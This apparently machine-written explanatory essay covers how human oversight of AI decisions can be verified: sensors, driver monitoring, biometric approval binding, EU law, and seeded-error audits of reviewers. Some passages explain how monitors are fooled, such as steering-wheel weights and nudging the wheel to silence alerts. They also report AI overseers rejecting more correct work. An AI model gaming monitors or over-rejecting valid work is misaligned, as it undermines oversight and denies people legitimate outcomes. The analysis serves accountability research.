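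But we shouldn't credit deliberate review with catching errors that reviewers miss. For a fair comparison, suppose the participants had also worn EEG headsets connected to the benefits office's decoder (80% sensitivity and 80% specificity) and had noticed only the wrong recommendations they rejected. The decoder would have flagged 80% of the 58% they noticed and 20% of the 42% they missed, or about 55% of all wrong recommendations.

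| Method | Wrong recommendations rejected or flagged | Correct recommendations rejected or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' final decisions | 58% (last block) | About 10–21% (first block) |
| Decoder (hypothetical) | 55% | 20% |
| Participants' first answers, if 80% are right | 80% | 20% |

On these figures, the decoder does almost as well as the final decisions. The comparison favors the decoder, because its 80% comes from a maze game in which a wrong move was immediately obvious, unlike a faint heart murmur. The decoder's flag also only indicates that something needs another look, whereas a participant who rejects a recommendation supplies a different diagnosis.

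The decoder would be more useful if people notice errors but defer to the AI anyway. The heart-sound experiment offers some evidence that they do, since participants who judged first often had the right answer and then switched to the AI's wrong one. Their brain activity or hesitation might have revealed the disagreement.

The participants had already recorded it, though, by answering before they saw the recommendation. If 80% of first answers are right, those answers will conflict with 80% of the AI's wrong recommendations and 20% of its correct ones, as the last row of the table shows. The benefits office could likewise have caseworkers decide each claim from the payslips before seeing the recommendation, then send every disagreement to a second caseworker. This requires no sensors, but it takes up much of the time the AI system was supposed to save.

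## Do eye tracking and biometrics show that a person is overseeing?

An office that can't afford a second caseworker to review disagreements may want proof that the first is doing the job, and sensors look like a cheap way to get it. An eye tracker can record whether the caseworker looked at the payslips, and a fingerprint reader can record who approved the refusal. Here the signals are evidence about the overseer rather than the AI system's output.

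A caseworker who oversees a decision must at least be present, look at the evidence, notice what matters in it, and judge whether the AI's recommendation is right. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* describes oversight as "active involvement", which rules out someone who looks at the screen but never evaluates anything.

| Measurement | Present | Looked | Noticed | Judged |
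|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face or fingerprint check | Yes, at that moment | No | No | No |
| Time on screen | Weak evidence: a file can stay open in an empty room | No | No | No |
| Gaze | Yes, but not who it was | Yes | Weak evidence | No |
| Heart rate | Yes, if someone is wearing the sensor | No | Weak evidence: exercise and worry also raise it | No |
| EEG | Yes, if someone is wearing the electrodes | No | Some evidence, if an ErrP follows an error | No |

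### Looking without noticing

In 2013, the psychologists Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report seeing it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

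People can miss something in plain view because their attention is on another task, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Expertise seems to offer little protection. Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (2022) combined 14 studies with 1,153 people in *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* They found that 56% of experts and 62% of novices missed an unexpected object, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

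Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, found that professional fingerprint analysts missed a large gorilla hidden in a print more often than novices did. They interpret this as a sign of expertise, because experts filter out whatever is irrelevant to the match. By the same reasoning, someone looking for cancer isn't necessarily at fault for missing a gorilla. This defence is fair, but it is less reassuring about overseers, whose job includes spotting problems that nobody told them to look for.

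People can also look at the thing they are searching for and fail to recognise it. *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning* distinguishes between radiologists who miss a disease because they never examined the affected area and those who examined it but didn't recognise the abnormality. An eye tracker can show that a radiologist never looked at the area. But it may record the same gaze from a radiologist who stares at a tumour and sees nothing wrong as from one who diagnoses it correctly.

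### Doctors looking at AI advice

*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people look harder when an AI system is wrong. Fifty-six medical students and doctors judged whether each of 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lung. The researchers wrote the AI's recommendations themselves and made six of them wrong. Half the participants could also open a card identifying which part of the X-ray to check.

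| When the AI was wrong | Without the card | With the card |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze shifts between the AI's answer and the X-ray, per case | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| Time spent looking at the X-ray, per case | 4.3 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 51.2% | 56.5% |

Participants looked harder at the X-ray when the AI was wrong, and harder still if they had the card. But there were only two possible answers, so they would have rejected 50% of the wrong recommendations by guessing. Han, Ouyang and colleagues don't treat the higher rejection rate with the card as evidence of better diagnosis. They also warn that frequent gaze shifts may reflect uncertainty or a difficult case, and that gaze doesn't directly show that a person verified the recommendation.

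The software also logged deliberate checks, such as zooming in on the X-ray or opening the card. The published percentages imply that participants who made such a check rejected the wrong recommendation 60% of the time without the card and 67% with it, compared with about 47% and 50% for those with no recorded check. A deliberate check is therefore some evidence of a better decision, but at least a third of the participants who checked still accepted the wrong answer. Participants also chose when to check, so the checking may not have caused the difference.

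Doctors can also judge well with little visible checking. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive-care doctors examined simulated patients and chose drug doses before seeing an AI system's advice. They said they would stop a machine from carrying out 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They fixated 37% more often on unsafe recommendations than on safe ones, but didn't look back at the patient's chart or monitor any more after unsafe advice.

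The clinicians may not have needed to look at the chart again after the AI made its recommendation, because they had already studied it and the unsafe doses were extreme. A hospital that required another look after every recommendation would have recorded many of these good decisions as unchecked.

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at the eye-tracking data from the same experiment. They found no strong link between how far the advice changed a doctor's dose and either how often the doctor looked at it or blinking. The sample was small, partly because the equipment is hard to use reliably and only 19 of the 38 doctors had usable gaze data, so a real link could have gone undetected. An employer that relied on eye tracking would also have to decide what to do about people without usable data.

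### What driver monitoring measures

Carmakers have tried to measure supervision for longer than most industries. Tesla's Autopilot steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when needed. Early versions checked this with a torque sensor, which measured the turning force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. When NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, closed its first investigation of Autopilot, it had found no defect trend. Its closing record describes a "strike out" rule Tesla had added, under which drivers who ignored the alerts lost Autopilot for the rest of the drive.

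Torque shows that something is pulling on the wheel, not necessarily a driver. The Autopilot Buddy, a weight that clipped onto the wheel, silenced the alerts, and in 2018 NHTSA told its maker to stop selling it. The sensor could also miss drivers who were holding the wheel. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Tesla owners describe getting alerts while their hands were on the wheel.

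Cameras come closer to measuring attention. General Motors has used one since 2017 to check where drivers are looking, so it can let them take their hands off the wheel on certain roads. In 2021, Tesla began using its cabin camera to detect inattentive drivers.

NHTSA's second investigation of Autopilot, which ended in 2024, was much more critical. It concluded that Tesla's "weak driver engagement system" didn't suit a system that let drivers do so little, and that this led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. Misuse appeared to play a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. According to IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall*, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle in 211 crashes where an attentive driver could have avoided the collision or made it less severe. Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths*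 reports that drivers in 78 crashes had at least five seconds to react but failed to avoid the hazard.

These figures show that some drivers were inattentive despite the monitoring. The figures come from crashes that NHTSA investigated, so they can't show how often supervision fails or whether Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving.

Tesla issued a recall to strengthen the checks. According to NHTSA's summary of Tesla's filing, the company accepted that Autopilot's controls may in some circumstances be insufficient for a system that needs constant human supervision. NHTSA then opened another investigation into whether the recall had worked. In September 2026, a Democratic member of Congress urged the agency to act on misuse of Tesla's systems, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

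Even a camera that caught every sleeping driver wouldn't solve the whole problem. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes how researchers at Volvo Cars tested this on a track. Drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes as it followed another vehicle. That vehicle then swerved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a large garbage bag, and the automation did not respond.

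Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. The researchers had also explained the system's limits and told the drivers that they were responsible for supervising it. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle.

Only drivers who highly trusted the automation crashed, and requiring people to keep their hands on the wheel didn't change how they responded. Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers didn't understand that they needed to act. They presumably saw the car or the bag and expected the automation to deal with it. In terms of the four claims, these drivers were present and looking, and may well have noticed the obstacle, but they misjudged what they needed to do about it.

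Automation can improve a driver's gaze but make their driving worse after they take over. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* cites an experiment in which people with automatic steering looked further ahead more often than people steering for themselves. Yet they drove less steadily after taking over to avoid an obstacle. One explanation is that steering normally links what drivers see to what their hands do, and this link weakens when the car steers.

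Drivers also learn how to stop a monitor's warnings without necessarily learning to supervise the car. In a study published in 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, gave 14 people a Tesla for a month. The drivers triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about half of them while they had at least one hand on the wheel. As they got used to the warnings, they responded quickly, often by nudging the wheel, and then went back to other activities sooner.

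The same could happen at the benefits office if caseworkers had to keep each payslip open for 20 seconds. Some would open it and check their phones. Even if a camera checked where they were looking, some would look at the payslip while thinking about something else. The log becomes less informative once people know what they are rewarded for.

### Binding an approval to an action

Biometric checks avoid some of these difficulties because they are meant to prove something narrower. AI agents can send money or delete files, and companies want to be sure that a person authorised the action. Gervais (2026) argues in *What proof of human presence must mean* that a biometric check should both establish that a human is present and link that person's deliberate approval to a specific action. The article appeared in Biometric Update, a trade publication for an industry that would profit from selling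 such checks.

The commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong. A face scan at 9 a.m. shows who logged in, but it doesn't show who approved a refusal at 4 p.m. General permission given to an AI agent doesn't show that the person agreed to everything the agent later did with it.

Some companies are already building products around the idea. *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (Burt, 2026) reports that a company called Token has introduced fingerprint authentication for AI agents. iProov, which sells face verification, has proposed an experimental protocol called the Human Approval and Presence Specification (HAPS). *iProov's experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents* (McConvey, 2026) describes it as a way to link "a machine-readable action" to a provider's assertion that a person was present and approved. According to *iProov publishes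 HAPS framework for human approval of AI agent actions* (Gadgets Magazine, 2026), iProov has released the rules and a partial software implementation for anyone to use.

In general, binding an approval to an action can work like this:

1. The AI agent writes out the exact action, such as "refuse claim 1182".
2. The screen shows the caseworker that action, and they confirm it with a fingerprint.
3. Their device uses a secret key to create a digital signature that is valid only for that text.
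4. The payment system checks the signature before it carries out the action.

If the agent changes "1182" to "1183", the signature no longer matches and the payment system rejects the instruction. A colleague can't approve the refusal from an unlocked computer, and one approval can't cover 50 refusals unless the text lists all 50. These safeguards also help assign responsibility, because the office can show which caseworker approved which refusal.

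The signature would be just as valid if the caseworker had approved the refusal after four seconds without opening the payslips. The office could add the payslips to the signed text, but that would prove only that the software had included them.

Requesting a fingerprint for every action could also lead to the approval fatigue described earlier, so the check is probably more useful if the office saves it for a few consequential actions.

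### Using sensors to detect lapses

Sensors are better at showing that oversight has failed than that it has taken place. A caseworker can't check a recommendation against a payslip they have never seen. If the log shows that caseworkers opened the payslips in 700 of 1,000 cases, they checked at most 700 recommendations against payslips and may have checked none.

Gaze can lower that limit by identifying people who opened the evidence but barely looked at it. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) asked three radiologists to read 180 chest X-rays with boxes marking supposed AI findings. Twelve of the X-rays had no growth but had a box wrongly marking one. One radiologist accepted eight of these boxes, while the other two accepted one each.

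The radiologist who accepted the most wrong boxes also spent the least time on X-rays where the box was right, with a median of about 5 seconds compared with 13 and 15 for the other two. That radiologist's gaze covered 53% of the lungs, compared with 74% and 86% for the others. Three people are far too few to establish a rule, but a hospital could use this kind of pattern to decide whose readings need a second look.

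More detailed measurements might also predict failures. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) looked for warning signs in how 54 of the drivers in the Volvo experiments behaved before the obstacle appeared, and found three. If these signs hold for other drivers and roads, a car could warn someone who is looking at the road but unlikely to react. However, the prediction algorithm was developed from a single kind of test-track emergency, so it still needs much more testing.

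The training labels are a weakness here, as they were for the brain-signal decoders. In *Personalized Classification of Scenario-Derived Operational Driver-State Classes*, drivers wore sensors while following instructions such as "looking road", which meant actively scanning the road, mirrors and traffic. A classifier trained on these recordings can't learn to detect whether a driver noticed a cyclist, because the labels don't include that.

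Lapse detection also produces false alarms. An eye tracker can lose track of someone's pupils, and a caseworker may have read a payslip earlier in the day, much as the intensive-care doctors had already studied the chart. Fatigue is weaker evidence of a lapse than an unopened payslip, because tired people can still check a case properly. An office should therefore use these signals to return a case or suggest a break, and ask the caseworker before assuming neglect.

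*Adaptive automation* describes two ways a car can respond to a distracted driver. In the first, the car drives itself but makes the driver take over when they are distracted. In the second, the driver steers and the car takes over when they are distracted. The paper notes that drivers may ignore a system that only issues alerts. The second design keeps drivers in practice, just as caseworkers would stay in practice if they decided claims before seeing the AI system's recommendation.

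EU law already uses gaze this way in cars. Since July 2026, all new cars have had to include a system that warns drivers who seem distracted. The law doesn't treat the absence of a warning as proof that the driver was paying attention.

### Emotion recognition at work

The AI Act limits what an employer may infer from these measurements. Article 5 bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes data about how people's bodies work and how they behave.

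The Act's preamble lists examples of emotions, including anger, surprise and satisfaction. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and gives the example of systems that detect tired pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, published in February 2025, also exclude fatigue. The benefits office could therefore use a camera to detect whether a caseworker is falling asleep without breaking this ban, but not whether they are angry or sad.

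Attention is harder to classify. The guidelines allow a school to use eye tracking during an online exam to see where students are looking, because this doesn't infer an emotion. But they treat emotion recognition as prohibited when a school uses it to infer students' interest and attention. By analogy, the benefits office could record that a caseworker looked at the March payslip, but using the caseworker's facial expression to infer boredom would be much harder to defend.

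It is unclear whether a decoder that detects ErrPs is detecting an emotion. Its developer could argue that noticing an error is a thought, not an emotion. But the Act lists surprise as an emotion, and the decoder may be unable to distinguish surprise from noticing an error. No court appears to have decided the point, and the guidelines don't bind the courts.

The safety exception would probably help a factory more than a benefits office. The guidelines limit it to protecting life and health, and exclude interests such as preventing theft or fraud. A factory could make a good case that the exception covers a brake that responds to a worker's alarm at a robot. A benefits office would struggle to present a system that monitors its caseworkers' emotions as a safety device, even though wrongly refusing benefits can do serious harm. Under the guidelines, the medical exception doesn't cover general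 monitoring of stress or burnout at work either.

The Act lists emotion recognition systems as high-risk, even those that qualify for an exception. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply in December 2027, these systems will need human oversight too, so an employer that uses one to watch an overseer will have to assign someone to oversee that system.

### Biometric and neural data

Under the GDPR, using biometric data to identify someone requires explicit consent or another special justification. Employees often can't consent freely, because they may fear the consequences of refusing. The requirement would usually cover a fingerprint check on approvals but not a gaze log that isn't used to identify anyone, though the GDPR's ordinary rules on personal data would still apply to the log. The law is therefore often strictest about the fingerprint check, even though it reveals the least about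 what the caseworker was thinking.

The GDPR has no separate category for brain data, though EEG recordings could count as health data if they reveal something about a person's health. Some US states have gone further. In 2024, California added neural data to the sensitive information that its privacy law protects. The definition covers measurements of nervous system activity, including EEG. It excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, such as a guess about someone's thoughts based on where they looked. The law covers employees of the larger private companies it regulates, but it doesn't apply to public agencies such as a benefits office.

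Colorado also passed a law on neural data in 2024, but it applies only to data used for identification, and the state's general privacy act doesn't cover people acting as employees. For both reasons, the law might not cover an employer that records a worker's EEG to check whether they are paying attention.

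## How can a claim of human oversight be tested?

A sensor log can show that a caseworker was at their desk with the payslips open, but not that they would have stopped a wrong refusal. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), Langer, Lazar and Baum describe two ways to check a claim of oversight. An auditor can use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has had training and whether the system has a stop button, or run an experiment to see whether overseers notice and correct wrong outputs. A checklist is cheap, but an office could pass it without ever catching a mistake. Although an experiment takes money and expertise, it measures whether overseers catch mistakes, which is what people care about. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest adding an experiment when the checklist doesn't give a clear result.

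That order suits the benefits office, because some claims of oversight fail on basic facts about the job.

### Questions about the caseworker's job

An auditor could start with five questions:

1. Which decision can the caseworker change?
2. What do they see before they decide?
3. How much time do they have?
4. Do they have the authority to disagree?
5. What happens when they object?

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) recommends stating whether a person only reviews a system, can intervene in it, or has final authority over what it does. The caseworker should have final authority over each claim. If they can only attach a comment to a refusal that goes out anyway, they lack that authority and the audit can end without further tests.

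To find out what the caseworker sees, the auditor should work through some claims on the office's own software. They should note how many clicks it takes to reach the payslips and whether the AI's recommendation appears first.

One test is whether reviewers have enough time. A caseworker who needs three minutes to read the evidence for each claim can check 140 claims in a seven-hour day. If the office assigns them 400, they have about a minute for each and can't be checking them all.

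Authority is harder to establish, because the official policy may be misleading. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) gives two examples of schemes that formally had human oversight. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish jobcentres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories. Advisers could override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, performance targets led many employees to process notices without proper review. The auditor should therefore talk to caseworkers in private and ask what happens to people who often disagree with the system.

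Finally, the auditor can pick ten past objections and check whether the office reversed each refusal and paid the claimant, and whether anyone told the vendor about the mistake. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI learning assistant's conversations with students. The tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered, even after the researchers improved the software. Their doubts were reasonable, because the university had used their feedback to update the assistant only once.

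### The removal question

A caseworker may have the time and authority to stop wrong refusals and still never do it. So the auditor should also ask whether outcomes would differ if the office replaced the caseworker with a recording of their typical reactions. The recording would match the caseworker's usual pause length and rates of approval and rejection, but its responses would not depend on the claim on the screen.

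Removing the caseworker is not a sufficient test of oversight. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares a person to a gate if a process requires their approval, and to a switch if they can redirect a process that would otherwise run by itself. If the software waits for a click, the caseworker is a gate, and removing them stops every payment and refusal. That shows the caseworker is necessary, but a person who routinely approves everything is just as necessary and oversees nothing. The recording, by contrast, keeps the caseworker's clicks and removes only their judgment.

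Researchers can run this kind of comparison directly when the overseer is software. *ReplayRCA* (2026) used replays of AI agents' work to measure how much damage AI supervisors prevented, and counted how often the supervisors intervened in runs that would have succeeded anyway. An office can't rerun a day's work with the same caseworker, but it can compare the caseworker's decisions with the recording's on claims where it has since established the right answer.

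If the AI system gets every claim right for a week and an attentive caseworker approves them all, the recording would have produced nearly the same outcomes. Baum and Laux point out that watching and deliberately not intervening can still be oversight, because the person would have stopped a bad output. The auditor needs bad outputs to find out whether the caseworker would stop them.

An alarm based on ErrPs could also pass the removal test. In the earlier example, the decoder flagged eight of the ten bad recommendations that the caseworker had noticed, whereas a recording would have flagged about two. But an arrangement that passes still has to meet the four conditions from Sterz and colleagues.

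### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that an auditor places among real cases. At the benefits office, the auditor could copy an old claim that the office correctly paid, change the AI's recommendation to a refusal, and leave in the payslip that contradicts the refusal. Because the claim is a copy, nobody loses money if the caseworker approves the refusal.

Recent tests of AI reviewers offer some lessons for designing tests of human oversight. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted subtle, clear and blatant errors in scientific papers. It spread 12 errors over three copies of each paper, so that no copy had an unrealistic number, and included a clean copy to count false alarms. Clean cases matter because a caseworker who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

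Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. Every AI system missed the same seven, and in all seven Litvak had deleted information rather than inserted a mistake. People may have different weaknesses, but the breast-screening readers described earlier also did badly when the AI left something out. The auditor should therefore include claims where the AI's summary omits a payslip.

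Suppose the caseworker catches 9 of 20 seeded errors, a detection rate of 45%. Twenty is a small sample, so the 95% interval around that rate is wide, from about 26% to 66%. The number of seeded errors needed for a margin of *m* either way is roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *m*²

where *p* is the detection rate. The auditor doesn't know *p* in advance and can use 0.5, which gives the largest *n*. For a margin of ten percentage points, *n* is about 96. For five points it is about 384.

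At one seeded error per 100 claims, 96 errors require 9,600 claims. A caseworker who checks 140 claims a day would need about 69 working days. Ten caseworkers could do it in seven days, but the result would measure the team's performance and give little information about any one caseworker's.

The detection rate shows how many mistakes reach claimants. If the AI system is wrong in 3% of 10,000 cases, it makes 300 errors. An overseer who catches 45% of them stops 135 and misses 165. Because the test used only 20 seeded errors, the true number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 100 to 220.

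Without a test, people have to assume how often reviewers correct errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of a US food-benefit programme, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that AI flags. When people reviewed only the flagged cases, 21 jurisdictions met the target if reviewers corrected every flagged error, but only 17 did if they corrected 60%. The simulation makes its assumption explicit and varies it, while an office that says only that a human checks every case is making a similar assumption without giving a number.

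Other industries already test people this way. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) note that the US Transportation Security Administration projects fake weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory doesn't. Leading AI companies have begun to use seeded flaws to test the software that monitors their AI agents, but according to Pistillo and colleagues, none has run or published a comparable test of the people who review the software's alerts.

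One proposed test is to seed flaws across everything the agents do and count those that neither the software nor the reviewers catch. The same test would suit an office where software decides which claims a caseworker sees. If the software passes on only half the bad claims and the caseworker catches 45% of those, the office catches 22.5% of all bad claims. Testing only the caseworker would give a figure of 45%, because it would leave out the bad claims the software never passed on.

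### Why override rates and review times mislead

How often caseworkers override an AI system doesn't show how many of its errors they catch, though offices may prefer to rely on this rate because they already have it. Suppose two caseworkers each handle 10,000 claims, of which the AI system gets 300 wrong, and each overrides 200 of its recommendations. If one overrides only wrong recommendations and the other picks at random, the first catches 200 errors and the second catches about 6.

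| | Overrides only wrong outputs | Overrides at random |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 200 | 200 |
| AI errors corrected | 200 | about 6 |
| Correct outputs overturned | 0 | about 194 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 100 | about 488 |

With no overseer, the office would make 300 wrong decisions. The second caseworker makes the results much worse, but has the same override rate as the first. In effect, the second caseworker is the recording from the removal question.

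A rising override rate can be equally misleading. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested AI models as overseers and gave them increasingly long records of how the work had been done. The models rejected 21 percentage points more of the correct work, while their near-perfect detection of errors stayed the same.

High agreement with an AI system is also ambiguous. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations 95% of the time. As the EDPS notes, this could reflect justified trust or a lack of independent judgment. To tell which, one would also need to know how often VioGén was right.

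An override rate of zero is more informative. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing it, but this holds only over enough cases. If the AI system is wrong 3% of the time, there is about a 5% chance that it makes no errors in 100 claims (0.97¹⁰⁰), so even a perfect overseer would have nothing to override. Over 1,000 claims, the chance of no errors is practically zero.

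Some overrides only change the wording of a letter. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording how people and AI agents work together, separates overrides that refine an output from those that substitute a different decision. The standard would also keep the original output, the changes, the reviewer's name and their reasons. An auditor could then check whether the reasons match the payslips.

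But a log of overrides leaves out the approvals, which contain the missed errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends auditing a sample of agreements and asking reviewers for a written reason when they agree as well as when they disagree. The random checks by a second caseworker, suggested earlier, should include refusals that the first caseworker approved.

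Average review times can also hide rushed approvals. A caseworker who spends a minute on every claim has the same average as one who spends four seconds on nine claims and over nine minutes on the tenth. Individual times are more useful, because a four-second approval can't include a three-minute check. But a longer time doesn't show that the review was done well.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected its output, but often failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. The researchers conclude that neither activity nor confidence nor a correct final result is enough to show that someone is really overseeing an agent. The result can be correct simply because the agent made no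 mistake.

### What official guidance asks for

Regulators have published practical advice on oversight that is more detailed than the laws. In *Human review*, the ICO, the UK regulator, sets out what it expects organisations to do. The EDPS covers working conditions, training and audits. A guide from Spain's AI agency, AESIA (2025), explains how companies could comply with Article 14 of the AI Act.

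| | ICO | EDPS | AESIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | A log of overrides, with reasons | Regular external audits of how much overseers rely on the system | Both the system's proposal and the person's final action |
| Role and working conditions | Manageable caseloads, independence, and influence over senior decisions | Enough time, fair conditions, and no fear of consequences for overriding | A person who validates each action, in most high-risk uses |
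| Training | Adequate training and appropriate qualifications | Training that includes examples of the system's failures | Training with an assessment at the end |
| Testing overseers | Optional "mystery shopping" with misleading information | Simulated anomalies and second reviewers | A "forced error" mode that produces wrong outputs on purpose |

In AESIA's example, the system proposes an amount of aid that doesn't fit a family's income and needs. The official has to notice the error, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right range.

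AESIA would allow deliberate errors only in a test environment, because in live work they could cause real ones. But the EDPS praises the live X-ray tests for keeping screeners alert. AESIA's caution makes sense if a seeded error could reach a family. However, caseworkers in a test environment know they are being tested, so they may concentrate harder than usual. An office could use AESIA's method during training and later put copied claims into live work, provided the software blocks them from producing a payment or a letter.

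None of these documents sets a minimum acceptable detection rate. The ICO asks organisations to document their own accuracy targets and tolerances. The EDPS sees an urgent need for standard measures of how well oversight works. Until such measures exist, an office could meet most of the criteria in the table with good paperwork and still let 165 of 300 errors through.

According to Data Protection Report (2019), a legal blog, the ICO once said that monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and can't demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. Catching seeded errors is one way for a careful reviewer to demonstrate this, since one who mostly agrees with a good system may otherwise have little evidence of their work.

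### Objections to seeded errors

The most obvious objection to testing is its cost. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that experiments need specialists, that results from one workplace may not apply to another, and that it is unclear how often to repeat them. But a small test can expose a serious failure. If a caseworker catches none of 20 seeded errors, their true detection rate is probably below about 16%, so the office knows it has a problem without seeding another 76.

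Sometimes an office can show that it doesn't need the review. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) recommends that an organisation that can tolerate an error rate of *q* check about 3/*q* outputs and find no errors before it stops reviewing. For an error rate of 1%, that means 300 outputs without an error. This makes sense for internal summaries, but the law may still require a benefits office to give claimants a human decision, however accurate its software is.

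Caseworkers may also resent being tricked and start to see every difficult claim as a trap. The office should tell them in advance that some claims will be tests, and use the results to fix caseloads and screens before it blames anyone. If caseworkers expect punishment, they will probably reject more claims to be safe, which is another reason to include clean cases. Some may welcome the tests, because a seeded error lets the office tell them straight away whether they caught it. The tutors in the study by Faas and colleagues disliked not knowing whether their work had any effect.

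The most serious objection is that overseers learn to recognise the seeds. A copied claim, for example, might have an old date or an odd reference number. People also behave differently when they suspect a test, so Pistillo and colleagues think such tests plausibly overstate how much reviewers catch in real work. The auditor can base the seeds on mistakes the AI system has made, change them often, and compare the result with the errors a second caseworker finds in a random sample of approved claims. If caseworkers catch 45% of the seeds but only 30% of the real errors, the office should use the lower figure.

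Seeding can also improve the performance it measures, because people tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare. If the AI system is wrong in 1% of claims and the auditor adds one seeded error per 100 claims, caseworkers see about twice as many errors. This helps while the seeding continues, but the measured detection rate may not hold after it stops. The office would therefore do better to keep a low level of seeding permanently than to run one large test every few years.

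Seeded errors can't test everything. A caseworker might catch every contradictory payslip and still miss that the system refuses one group of claimants more often than another. Errors are also hard to seed in decisions with no agreed right answer, such as how much hardship justifies an emergency payment. For these decisions, the auditor has to read cases and discuss them with the people who decided them. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining such case reviews with numerical results in any event.

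### Reporting implicit signals honestly

An office that records gaze, pauses or brain activity can describe what it does accurately without calling it oversight. The figures below are hypothetical.

| Use of the signals | What the office could say | What it should also report |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | "Caseworkers' gaze and pauses helped train this software." | Which signals it used, and whether the caseworkers knew |
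| Lapse detection | "The software returned 300 of 1,000 claims because the caseworker hadn't opened the payslips." | How many of those returns were mistaken, and that the other 700 may not have had a proper check |
| Prompt for review | "After an alarm, caseworkers looked again at 206 of 1,000 claims and changed 9 decisions." | How many errors a random check found among the other 794 |

"Human in the loop" is a poor description of any of the three rows because it would fit them all. *Humanwashing* (2026) calls one common definition of the phrase so vague that it is practically meaningless.

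The distinction between training and review also matters legally. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, distinguishes an officer who gives feedback to a model during training from one who reviews its outputs and corrects their errors. An office that trains its software on a caseworker's gaze shouldn't cite that gaze as evidence of review when a claimant asks who reviewed the decision to refuse their claim.

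The office can test whether prompts for review are worthwhile by reopening 206 flagged claims and 206 randomly chosen ones, without telling caseworkers which are which. If caseworkers correct no more mistakes in the flagged claims than in the random ones, the office should drop the headsets and keep the random reviews.
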